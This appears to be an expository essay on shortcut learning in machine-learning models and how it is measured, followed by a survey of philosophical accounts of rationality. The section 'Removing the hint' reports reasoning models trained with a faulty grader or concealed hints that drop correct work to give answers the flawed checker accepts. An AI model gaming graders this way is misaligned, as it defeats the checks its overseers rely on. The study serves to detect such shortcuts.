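Δ compares one part of the out-of-distribution data with the whole of it. If sentences containing "not" are harder in every dataset, Δ will be negative even if the change of dataset made no difference. A better measure would subtract the same gap on the in-distribution data, to show how much of the difficulty is new. *iid_acc* can't be used for this because it is a different kind of score. For "not", it is also computed from 8,708 examples, which almost certainly come from the training set, since the whole MNLI test set has only 9,796 pairs. A model gets most of its training examples right, so a threshold of 70 excludes little.

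Another problem is that an F1 score can be low even when the model is usually right. The sentiment model scored 60.3 on all the Amazon reviews, so a Δ of −25.4 means that it scored 34.9 on those containing "worst". Haraguchi and colleagues do not state how they combined the scores for the three labels, but a common method is to average them with equal weight. Suppose that 90% of the reviews containing "worst" are negative, and that the model labels every review containing the word as negative. It would be right 90% of the time, but its F1 would be 94.7 for the negative label and 0 for the other two, an average of 31.6. Its Δ would then be −28.7, which is worse than the published figure.

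If F1 instead pooled all the answers, it would equal accuracy, and the model would be right on 34.9% of the reviews with "worst". Since the model labeled 97.5% of these reviews negative, at most about 37% could really be negative, which is hard to believe of Amazon reviews that contain "worst". So equal weighting of the three labels seems more likely, and the drop for "worst" may mostly reflect how rare the other two labels are among these reviews.

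Generality doesn't show that the word caused the label. A perfect classifier would also have a high *g* for "worst", because most reviews containing the word are negative for reasons also clear from the rest of the text. Testing for causation requires changing only the word and seeing whether the label changes.

Input reduction comes closer to such a test, since the model did give the label when only the trigger was unmasked. But a sentence consisting mostly of masks is an unusual input. And if the label never changes as words are masked, the procedure keeps whichever word is left last. If a model labels a fully masked pair neutral, then many neutral pairs would yield a "trigger" that has no effect, and "soon" could be one of these. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that such patterns are genuine and have no procedure for validating the shortcuts they find.

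### Why the model did so well on ANLI

The inference model scored 77.8 on ANLI, which looks far too high. According to the appendix, the model was roberta-large-mnli, a large RoBERTa tuned on MNLI. But in *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained a large RoBERTa on MNLI and a similar dataset, and it got only 22.1% right on the test set from ANLI's third and hardest round, where guessing would give 33%.

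The choice of split probably explains this. Nie and colleagues gave each writer a passage and a label, and asked for a sentence that fit the label but would fool the current model. In the later rounds, writers had up to ten tries per passage. Sentences that failed to fool the model went into the training set. The test sets contain only sentences that did fool it and whose labels other people had confirmed. In the third round, the model's label differed from the writer's only 17.5% of the time.

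Haraguchi and colleagues used the training split and list its size as 100,459 pairs, which matches the third round. Their out-of-distribution data therefore consist mostly of examples that a closely related model had answered as the writer intended. The texts came from new sources, including news, fiction and court transcripts, but the set as a whole is much easier than the name "adversarial" suggests.

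This also complicates the most striking result, a Δ of −55.6, which means that F1 was only 22.2 on pairs with "not" in the second sentence. After each attempt, the writers saw the probability that the model gave to each label, so they could have noticed that negation caused errors and used more of it in the sentences that succeeded. If so, the weakness is real, but its size in this dataset is poor evidence of how often "not" would cause errors in text that wasn't written to trick the model.

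### Drops that need not come from a shortcut

Even a well-measured drop can have other causes. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, explain why such causes are hard to exclude for words like "not". They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if something else replaced the feature, in an example that has both the feature and the label.
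- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, in an example that has neither.

A director's name in a film review is rarely necessary or sufficient for the correct label, so a tester can check whether a model relies on it by swapping "Spielberg" for another director and seeing whether the answer changes. The word "not" is harder to test because it is often necessary for a contradiction but not sufficient for one. Removing it should change the answer, so a model that responds to the removal is not making a mistake. To find out whether the model treats "not" as sufficient, the tester has to keep the word and change the text around it until the correct label is different. These changes introduce new features, and the model may fail because of them.

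Joshi and colleagues show how much this matters with another well-known shortcut, answering "entailment" when the second sentence reuses the words of the first. The HANS dataset tests for this shortcut with pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The first sentence entails the second in only some of these pairs, so a model that relied only on the overlap would get those right and all the others wrong. Joshi and colleagues compared the results on HANS with those on MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the words in the second sentence appear in the first.

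| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, no entailment | MNLI overlap, entailment | MNLI overlap, no entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to depend heavily on overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly at all when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute this difference to grammar. To classify the HANS pairs without entailment correctly, a model must understand passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" or adverbs such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". These constructions are rare in MNLI, so the model had little chance to learn them.

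This is a convincing warning about the size of the drop, but it doesn't show that the model avoided the shortcut. If unfamiliar grammar simply made RoBERTa-large's answers less reliable, we would expect errors in both directions. But it was right on 99.9% of the entailment pairs, and nearly all its mistakes were in the direction that overlap predicts. It may have relied on overlap when it couldn't parse the sentence.

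The MNLI figure may also make the model look better than it is. An overlap threshold of 80% allows the second sentence to contain a new word, and in many contradictions that word is probably "not". A model could then avoid the overlap shortcut by using the negation shortcut instead. A fairer comparison would use sentence pairs with complete overlap, familiar grammar and no negations.

### Shifted data on which the shortcut still works

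The opposite error is to pass a model that succeeds because the new data contain the old cue, as happened when Hans could see around his blinders. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) examined this in question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. The paper ranked models trained on a dataset called SQuAD in two ways, one of which used their scores on five other datasets that researchers commonly treat as out-of-distribution tests.

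The other ranking was based on reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase close to words from the question. For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's own validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much lower accuracy was on the second group.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. Scores on TriviaQA agreed well with the ranking by shortcuts (0.81), but scores on SearchQA (0.25) and NaturalQuestions (0.09) hardly did. The ordinary in-distribution test on SQuAD reached 0.70, so it would have been more useful for avoiding shortcuts than either of those two supposedly harder tests. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relies 23% more on shortcuts.

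Part of the reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues trained new models on each of the other datasets, and all of these models relied on the same shortcuts to some degree. On average, accuracy fell about five times as much for models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA as for the model trained on SQuAD. But TriviaQA, though among the worst datasets for training, was among the best for exposing shortcuts.

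A broader version of the problem concerns a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers test many models on familiar and shifted data, the models that do better on one usually do better on the other. Miller and colleagues stated this formally in 2021. Let *A* be a model's accuracy on in-distribution data, *B* its accuracy on shifted data, and Φ⁻¹ a function that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds if some number *a* and a small ε satisfy

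|Φ⁻¹(*A*) − *a* · Φ⁻¹(*B*)| ≤ ε for every model.

When *a* is positive, the models lie close to a rising line. Many researchers took this as an encouraging sign that shortcuts were rare in practice, because shortcuts that raised scores on familiar data and lowered them elsewhere would make the line fall.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the tests are at fault because most standard datasets do not shift the harmful correlations, so models that exploit them score no worse. In the stars and moons example, the three rules' scores under the mild shift form a perfect rising line when plotted against their in-distribution scores, and their scores with random locations form a perfect falling line. The line changes direction when location agrees with the label as often as shape does, at 90%.

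Models can rely heavily on shortcuts even when those with higher accuracy on the original dataset also have higher accuracy on the shifted one, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a condition for a reliable test, namely that the shift reverses the non-causal correlation or weakens it enough. A 2025 news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, recommends preferring datasets that do not show this pattern.

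Reversing the cue can change which training method performs better. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training of text classifiers with invariant risk minimisation, which uses several sets of training data and looks for a predictor that works equally well in all of them. It tests both methods on three datasets, with three ways of creating a misleading correlation. Ordinary training did better on familiar data in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points, but the invariant method did better in all nine when the cue was reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

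A single shifted dataset can also mix examples on which the shortcut works with examples on which it fails. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four collections, and the 71,433 test images came from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for the subset of test images with the lowest correlation and found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which it was −0.60. Models with higher familiar accuracy tended to do worse on these images, but this didn't show in the overall results because they did much better on the rest.

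A search for subsets with a negative correlation will tend to find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used one group of models for the search and a different group for the final correlation. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost none, so the method does not simply collect difficult cases. The search also largely failed on one dataset of drawings and photographs, where the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held 6% of the images. In pictures from wildlife cameras, the selected images made sense as a group, with many animals partly out of view or photographed in infrared.

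Still, a falling line doesn't prove that the models took a shortcut. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the correlation negative.

### Crossing the task and the cue

The robot study *When Listening Becomes Easier* swaps the cues between tasks, so the only unfamiliar thing in its test is the combination of task and cue. It therefore avoids the problem that Joshi and colleagues found in HANS.

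In the main simulation, a robot arm learned two tasks involving bowls, and the camera viewed each task from a different angle. The test swapped the angles. A robot counted as following this cue if, when its gripper first closed, the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl. In a second simulation, the robot had to put a cube on one of two mats, and the cue was the colour of the background. A real robot had to move a cup to the left or right, and the cue was the colour of the cup. The researchers later added a towel in the background as a second cue. The models differed in the pretrained network that processes the images and the instruction.

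| Task and cue | Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, crossed pairing | Followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowls, camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Bowls, camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Bowls, camera angle | SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| Cube, background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Real cup, cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Real cup, cup colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

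The success rates of π0 and SmolVLA both nearly collapsed on the bowls, so both drops look like shortcuts under the performance definition. But π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time, while SmolVLA never did.

Counting attempts at the cue's task can also miss some of the cue's influence. The researchers retrained the models with a method that makes the picture a less stable sign of which task to perform, so that the instruction becomes the easier guide. SmolVLA's success rate on the bowl task then rose from 10% to 73% on the crossed pairings and from 62% to 74% on the usual ones. The camera angle had apparently been disturbing the robot's movements even though it never sent the robot to the wrong bowl, so a rate of 0% doesn't rule out that the cue influenced the robot.

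Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a similar design for small language models in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*. In one task, the model has to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first number is at least 5. For 7 + 1, the shortcut gives "yes", but the correct answer is "no". The shortcut gives the wrong answer in half the test examples. Across three such tasks, models given ordinary training averaged 68.8 for accuracy and only 19.4 on the researchers' measure of robustness.

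In the training data, 70% of the labels follow the shortcut and only 30% follow the sum, so a model that learned the shortcut learned the rule that fit most of its labels. The experiment measures precisely which rule the model follows, but it provides little evidence about whether models would prefer the shortcut if the training labels were correct.

### Removing the hint

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, allow a test on individual answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, gave three small models of this kind problems in mathematics and in predicting what a piece of code does. They created an opportunity to cheat in three ways:

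- **A stated hint.** The prompt begins by reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is such and such, and gives the correct answer.
- **A concealed hint.** In the mathematics problems, the question's number is also its answer, and the model can learn this during training.
- **A faulty grader.** During training, the program that checks the answers also accepts any number divisible by 5, or in the code task any answer containing a 2.

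For the two kinds of hint, Zhang and colleagues ran the model with and without the hint. They classed the reasoning as a shortcut if the answer was correct with the hint and wrong without it. For the faulty grader, they graded the same answer with both the faulty grader and a correct one, and classed it as a shortcut if it passed only the faulty one.

In one example, 93 pupils all take mathematics, a foreign language or both. Of these, 70 take mathematics and 54 take a language, so 31 take both and 39 take only mathematics. A model trained with concealed hints answered 39 when the hint was present. Without the hint, it again worked out 39 but then changed its answer to 28 because of "typical problem constraints and options", although the question had offered no options. Another model, trained with the faulty grader, had to add 1 and 15 in the last step of an algebra problem. It wrote down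 both numbers correctly but answered 15, which is divisible by 5, instead of 16.

In both cases the model had done nearly all the work correctly, so it was able to solve the problem. The test shows that it failed because training had made its final answer depend on something other than that work.

One weakness of testing for shortcuts by removing a hint is that reasoning models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Suppose a model ignores the hint and solves a problem half the time. With one attempt with the hint and one without, it will be right only with the hint in a quarter of cases, and the test will class all of these as shortcuts. Repeating each condition many times would show whether the hint made a difference.

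The second weakness is that a model may copy the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway. The model will then also be right without the hint, so the test, which only establishes whether the model needed the hint, will not detect the copying.

Reading the written reasoning did not settle the matter either. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for shortcuts in it, F1 ranged from 0.22 to 0.66 across models and settings. Their own method interrupts the model after each step and makes it answer at once. It then measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are for the next token, that is, the next word or part of a word. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*, the score is

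*C* = Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is 0 when the model is certain and falls as it becomes less so. In shortcut runs the score tended to be high from the start, while in other runs it rose gradually. This detected shortcuts with an F1 of 0.63 to 0.95. A model should also be certain early when a problem is easy, however, and the researchers had deliberately selected difficult ones. On easy problems, early certainty would be weaker evidence of a shortcut.

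### Out of distribution for models trained on the web

Comparing datasets requires knowing what the model has already seen. This was simple with Zech's X-rays because the researchers chose the training hospitals. But many later models start from a network that someone else trained on a vast collection of text or images. Yu (2024) warns in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that this pretraining can leak information about the supposedly unseen test data. Yu proposes training from scratch or pretraining without labels, and testing on several new domains. Someone testing a finished commercial language model can't realistically do either kind of training.

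A different source no longer makes a dataset out of distribution for a model trained on most of the web. Wikipedia passages were new to a model that had learned inference only from MNLI, but a language model has usually been trained on them. "Out of distribution" can still mean outside the data used in the last stage of training, as it does for the robots. Their networks were pretrained on data covering many rooms and objects, but their demonstrations paired each task with one camera angle.

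Another possibility is to define the shift by the relation between the shortcut and the right answer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, do this for language models rewarded only for correct final answers. Let η be the share of possible problems on which the shortcut agrees with correct reasoning, and δ the least average error on the others. They derive that

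error on shifted problems ≥ (1 − η) · δ.

The number of training examples does not appear in this bound, and adding a billion more problems on which the shortcut works would not change η. The result assumes that the model uses only the shortcut, so it describes how much a shortcut hurts performance without showing that large models take one. But it does imply that a test must include problems on which the shortcut fails, whether or not the model has seen similar text.

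Chen and colleagues propose testing for shortcuts with mathematics problems whose prompts give rules that contradict the standard ones. A model gets these problems right if it applies the rules in the prompt, and wrong if it relies on what it has memorised. The test works even if the model was trained on every mathematics textbook, because that training is the source of the shortcut.

Crossed cues, removed hints and altered rules all share this advantage, since each sets the shortcut against the right answer within a single problem. But in all three, a tester can only change a cue that someone has thought of, and later models may train on a test once it is public. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for changes that nobody designed, such as a pandemic. Correlations that held throughout a model's training data can fail in data from after such an event.

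## What it means to call reasoning irrational

Haraguchi and colleagues call shortcut reasoning irrational. Whether they are right depends on the standard of rationality. Philosophers and psychologists use several: whether a person's beliefs are consistent with each other, whether the evidence supports them, whether the reasoning serves the person's goals, and how often reasoning of that kind arrives at the truth.

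### Coherence and the Linda problem

Under the coherence standard, a person's judgements are rational only if they obey logic and probability theory. Psychologists who are pessimistic about human reasoning usually rely on this kind of standard, which *Reason and Rationality* calls the Standard Picture.

The best-known test concerns the conjunction rule, which holds for any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

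Under the conjunction rule, A and B together can't be more probable than B alone, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which B happens. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow this rule by describing a fictional woman named Linda. She is 31, single, bright and outspoken, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second answer breaks the rule, and 85% of the students chose it.

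Tversky and Kahneman explain this by representativeness, meaning that people judge how well Linda matches a stereotype instead of how probable each statement is. When one group ranked eight statements about her by probability and another group ranked them by resemblance, the average ranks correlated at 0.98.

A person can easily resemble one group more than another and yet be less likely to belong to it. Suppose a city has 1,000 women who work as bank tellers, including 100 active feminists, and that Linda's description fits 10 of the feminists and 9 of the other 900. The description fits 10% of the feminist tellers but only 1.9% of all tellers. Yet all 19 women who match it are bank tellers, and only 10 of them are feminists.

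Perhaps people were instead judging how likely the description would be if Linda had each job. Tversky and Kahneman allow that this explanation could have some plausibility for Linda, but not for a tennis problem they gave to 93 other people. In October 1980, they asked what would happen if Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more likely than "Borg will lose the first set". This problem included no description whose likelihood people could have judged instead.

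Another possibility is that people took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Several versions of the Linda problem provide evidence on whether they did.

| Task | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
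| Choose which statement to bet on for a possible $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The added words exclude the suspected misreading, and most people still broke the rule. But the words may have caused a new misreading, since Tversky and Kahneman suspect that some people took "whether or not" as a hint that Linda leaned towards feminism. Their study of physicians is more convincing. The physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, and on average 91% ranked a pair of symptoms above the less likely symptom in the pair. When asked afterwards how they had understood a listed symptom, 60 of 62 said the patient might have others too.

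Training in statistics made a large difference only on the rating scale. When the two statements about Linda were mixed into a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule.

Such tests are easy to pass. Tversky and Kahneman point out that probability theory usually restricts only how judgements relate to each other and leaves open how probable any single event is. Someone who is 100% sure that Linda is a bank teller and 99% sure that she is a feminist bank teller obeys the conjunction rule, though nothing in the description supports either figure.

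### Whether the evidence supports the belief

We apply a different standard when we say that somebody has no good reason for a belief. Feldman and Conee (1985) define this standard in *Evidentialism*. An attitude towards a proposition (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement) is justified for a person at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time. Someone looking at a green lawn in daylight is justified in believing that there is something green ahead. Nobody is justified in believing that the number of ducks in the world is even, because the evidence favours neither answer, so the fitting attitude is to suspend judgement.

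This standard applies to beliefs, not to the people who hold them. Feldman and Conee describe a paranoid man who believes, without evidence, that someone is spying on him. He can't help it, so he doesn't deserve blame, but his belief is still unjustified.

A harder question is which evidence counts. Feldman and Conee discuss an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, in which a conceited young physicist presents a theory and is too absorbed in his own success to hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith says the physicist's belief in the theory is now unjustified. Feldman and Conee reply that if he really didn't notice the objection, his evidence hasn't changed, and neither has the justification for his belief. They place the fault in his character instead. This view, which may seem lenient, separates the use of evidence from the effort to gather it, and a person can be good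 at one and bad at the other.

Responding correctly to reasons requires both that the evidence supports the conclusion and that the person believes the conclusion because of that evidence. A detective who has fingerprints pointing to the butler, but accuses him out of a dislike of butlers, meets only the first condition. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman, 1979) makes the same point about logic. A person may have a justified belief that entails a conclusion, never connect the two, and accept the conclusion for an unrelated reason.

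Psychologists have found failures of this kind that a test of coherence would miss. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes an experiment by Ross, Lepper and colleagues in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told some people that they were doing very well and others that they were doing badly, whatever they answered. Afterwards they explained the deception and showed each person the sheet that had fixed the feedback in advance. People who had been praised still rated their ability well above the average group's ratings. Believing that the praise was fake is consistent with believing that one is good at the task, but these people had formed the second belief because of the praise and kept it after learning that the praise was fake.

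### Means and ends

Reasoning is instrumentally rational if it is a good means to the reasoner's goals, given what the reasoner believes. The bet in the Linda experiments is a simple example. A bet that Linda is a bank teller wins whenever a bet that she is a feminist bank teller would, and it also wins if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. Anyone who wants the $10 therefore has no reason to prefer the bet on "feminist bank teller", but 56% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman think betting helped some people avoid the mistake by making them consider when each bet would pay.

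That choice fails the standards of both coherence and means-ends reasoning, but evidence and goals can also conflict. In an example Feldman and Conee take from John Heil, Sally has fairly good evidence that her husband Burt is seeing another woman. If she came to believe it, her behaviour would lead to a divorce, and she would be better off staying married. Feldman and Conee say that the belief is justified and that Sally has a practical reason not to hold it. If she ignored the evidence, it would be fair to call her irrational by the standard of evidence but not by the standard of her goals.

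Stich gives a biological example in which being wrong is useful. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food with a distinctive flavour, then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when up to 12 hours separated the meal from the radiation. Stich suspects that most such illnesses in the wild also have causes other than food. If so, a rat that "concludes" that a flavour is dangerous is usually mistaken. He has no data on this, but his argument only requires that it be possible. Suppose eating a poisonous food harms a rat 100 times as much as skipping a harmless one. Avoiding a food is then the better choice whenever the chance of poison is above 1 in 101, so a rat following the best policy could be wrong about nearly every food it avoids.

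One could make true belief itself the goal of reasoning. In *Cognitive Success*, Schurz and Hertwig defend a consequentialist account of this general kind, in which the rationality of thinking depends on its success. Feldman and Conee would object that a person can believe something unsupported in a reckless attempt to reach the truth and happen to be right. That belief achieves the goal without being justified. But the objection is weaker against an account that counts successes over many beliefs, since a person who forms beliefs recklessly will rarely keep being right.

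### How often the process gets it right

Goldman's theory is of this kind, although he presents it as an account of justification, not rationality. He noticed that confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce many false beliefs, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection mostly produce true ones. He concluded that a belief gets its justification from the reliability of the process that causes it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs.

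The full theory has two parts, because reasoning from false premises can go wrong through no fault of the reasoning:

- If a belief comes from a reliable process that doesn't use other beliefs, such as sight, it is justified.
- If it comes from a process that does use other beliefs, it is justified when those beliefs are justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs from true ones.

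Reliability comes in degrees, and people speak of beliefs as more or less justified. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards away is more justified in believing it is there than someone who glimpses it in the distance. A process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable to justify a belief, so a justified belief can be false.

Under this theory, a person can have a justified belief without knowing that it is justified or being able to defend it. Goldman gives the example of people who have forgotten the excellent evidence on which they formed a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, David Armstrong had earlier compared some knowledge to the reading of a reliable thermometer, an instrument that has no reasons for what it shows.

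Goldman admits a serious difficulty, which philosophers now call the generality problem. One can describe the process behind a belief as sight, as sight at a distance, or as sight of this goat at this moment. The last process occurs only once, so it is right either always or never. Goldman thinks people normally have broad types of process in mind, but he can't say exactly how broad.

The environment matters as well. Stich describes a toad that learns after one bad experience to avoid a noxious millipede, yet will swallow small metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Treating small moving things as food usually works for toads in the wild, so it is a reliable process there. Stich is inclined to say that it is still the wrong inference to apply to pellets, though he sympathises with anyone who doubts that toads infer anything. Goldman leaves open whether reliability means the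 actual long-run frequency of true beliefs or the frequency in possible situations too. (In psychology, the view that a rule of thumb is rational when it fits its environment goes by the name of ecological rationality.)

### The careful reasoner whom a demon deceives

Descartes imagined a powerful demon that gives him false experiences, and asked how he could know that this wasn't happening. Lehrer and Cohen (1983), in *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, used the demon for another purpose. Imagine someone with exactly your experiences, memories and habits of reasoning, whose surroundings are nothing like what they seem because a demon controls what she perceives. She believes that she is reading a report at a table, for the same reasons that you do, and she is wrong. The argument against reliabilism is short:

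1. She is no less justified in her beliefs than you are in yours.
2. The processes that produce her beliefs are unreliable.
3. So, if you are justified, a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process.

Lehrer and Cohen support the first step by saying that justification concerns how well someone has pursued the truth, and she has pursued it as well as anyone could. They credit this criticism to Stewart Cohen, who developed it in *Justification and truth* (1984). He argues there that if her belief is appropriate to the evidence available to her, she isn't responsible for circumstances she can't know about.

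Some reliabilists deny that she is justified. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem*, they can say that she has an excuse. A person who takes a stranger's coat from a cloakroom because it looks exactly like her own had no right to take it, but nobody would blame her. Jonathan Sutton, who gives a reply of this kind, also does not equate justified beliefs with reasonable ones, so he can deny that the deceived woman is justified without calling her irrational. This reply may save reliability as a standard of justification, but it gives up the claim that unreliable reasoning is always irrational.

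Other reliabilists measure reliability somewhere else. In 1979 Goldman considered the reverse case, in which a benevolent demon makes beliefs formed by wishful thinking come true. He suggested, among other things, judging a process by how it performs in the actual world, wherever the believer is. In 1986 he proposed using "normal worlds", in which our general beliefs about the actual world are true. Sight is reliable in normal worlds, so the deceived woman's beliefs count as justified. But clairvoyance is unreliable in them, so it could never justify a belief, even in a world where it worked as well as sight does here. Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer instead use the believer's home world, meaning the surroundings that give her thoughts their content. This works well for someone the demon captured last night. It seems to help less if the demon has deceived her since birth, because then it is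 hard to say what other surroundings could have given her thoughts their content.

Goldman later distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified only if it comes from a process that is reliable where the person is. It is weakly justified if the process is unreliable there but the person is blameless. Laurence BonJour objected that the deceived woman seems just as justified as we are, yet Goldman gives her only the weaker kind. Dropping the requirement of unreliability would make our beliefs and hers both weakly justified, but it would also make a blameless brainwashing victim's beliefs weakly justified. Robert Audi points out that the deceived woman's beliefs have more in their favour than the victim's.

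Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña come closer to describing the case. They call a belief apt if the person formed it with an ability that is reliable in her present surroundings, and adroit if the ability would be reliable in better ones. The deceived woman's beliefs are adroit but not apt. Goldman doubts that ordinary people switch between these two meanings when they call a belief justified. He may be right, but the distinction still describes the case well.

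Lehrer and Cohen also distinguish two kinds of justification. In their coherence theory, a belief is personally justified if it is probable given everything the person accepts, including what she accepts about her own reliability. Verific justification is stricter and requires that the belief would still be probable if all the errors were removed from what she accepts. The deceived woman has only personal justification.

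The demon case also causes some trouble for the evidence standard. Kelly (2025), in *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, examines the challenge it poses to Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows. The deceived woman knows very little about her surroundings, so on that view she has much less evidence than you do. Under Feldman and Conee's standard, you both get the same verdict only if evidence includes how things seem.

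### The clairvoyant with no reason to trust the power

The deceived woman was meant to show that reliability isn't necessary for justification. BonJour supplied the opposite case in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. He has no other information about where the President is. His belief passes Goldman's simple test, but from his own point of view it is no better than a hunch, and BonJour concludes that it is irrational and unjustified. Rabinowitz (2006) writes in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* that cases like this indicate that reliability "is not sufficient for justification".

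BonJour's other examples are easier for a reliabilist to answer. In one, summarised in the lecture notes *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s*, Samantha believes that she is clairvoyant and concludes that the President is in New York despite evidence that he is elsewhere. The final version of the theory in Goldman's 1979 paper already covers this case, because it also requires that the person has no other reliable process available that would have led her to drop the belief. Samantha could have weighed the contrary evidence, so her belief is not justified under his theory.

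Norman has no such evidence. A reliabilist could still say that he should have noticed how strange it is to have a firm opinion about the President's whereabouts with no apparent source, and that ordinary reflection would have made him give it up. This seems right for an adult who knows how people usually find out such things. It would not apply to a creature that had always been clairvoyant, and its belief would look less irrational.

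Two philosophers have criticized the example itself. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, argues that BonJour wrongly assumes one can easily separate a person's subjective point of view from the psychological processes that produce their beliefs. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, says BonJour's arguments rely on a "highly questionable conception of epistemic rationality and responsibility".

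A small child trusts her eyes without any view about how reliable they are. If Norman needs a reason to trust his power, she seems to need one to trust them. Lehrer and Cohen accept a similar consequence, saying that someone who can't evaluate the reliability of his perceptual beliefs may have a lot of true information but not knowledge. They don't expect everyone to agree, and most people would probably rather say that the child knows there is a dog in front of her.

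### Whether experiments can show that people are irrational

Even if most people get the Linda problem wrong, it doesn't follow that people are irrational. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen claimed that no experiment could show that normal adults are irrational. His argument, as Stich reconstructs it, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. A speaker's competence is her underlying grasp of her language's grammar, and her performance is what she says. Tiredness, distraction or a poor memory can make her say things that her own grammar forbids, but nobody concludes from such slips that she doesn't know her language.

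Cohen argues that the only evidence for a theory of how people ought to reason is their intuitions about which particular inferences are good. Philosophers build the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions. A psychologist who wants to describe human competence in reasoning would use the same intuitions and idealise them in the same way. He concludes that the two theories must be identical, so human competence can't fall short of the correct principles. He attributes the mistakes people make to performance rather than competence.

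Some of the evidence fits this well. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted 24 physicians with their answers, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. Stich's main example, the selection task of Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, also has a version that people find easy. In the hard version, each of four cards is half covered, and the rule is that a card with a circle on the left has a circle on the right. People are asked which cards they need to uncover to test the rule. The correct choices are the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right, because only those could break the rule. Of 128 university students, 5 got this right. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope has a fivepenny stamp on it, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. People apparently had the ability to test this kind of rule but failed to use it on the circles.

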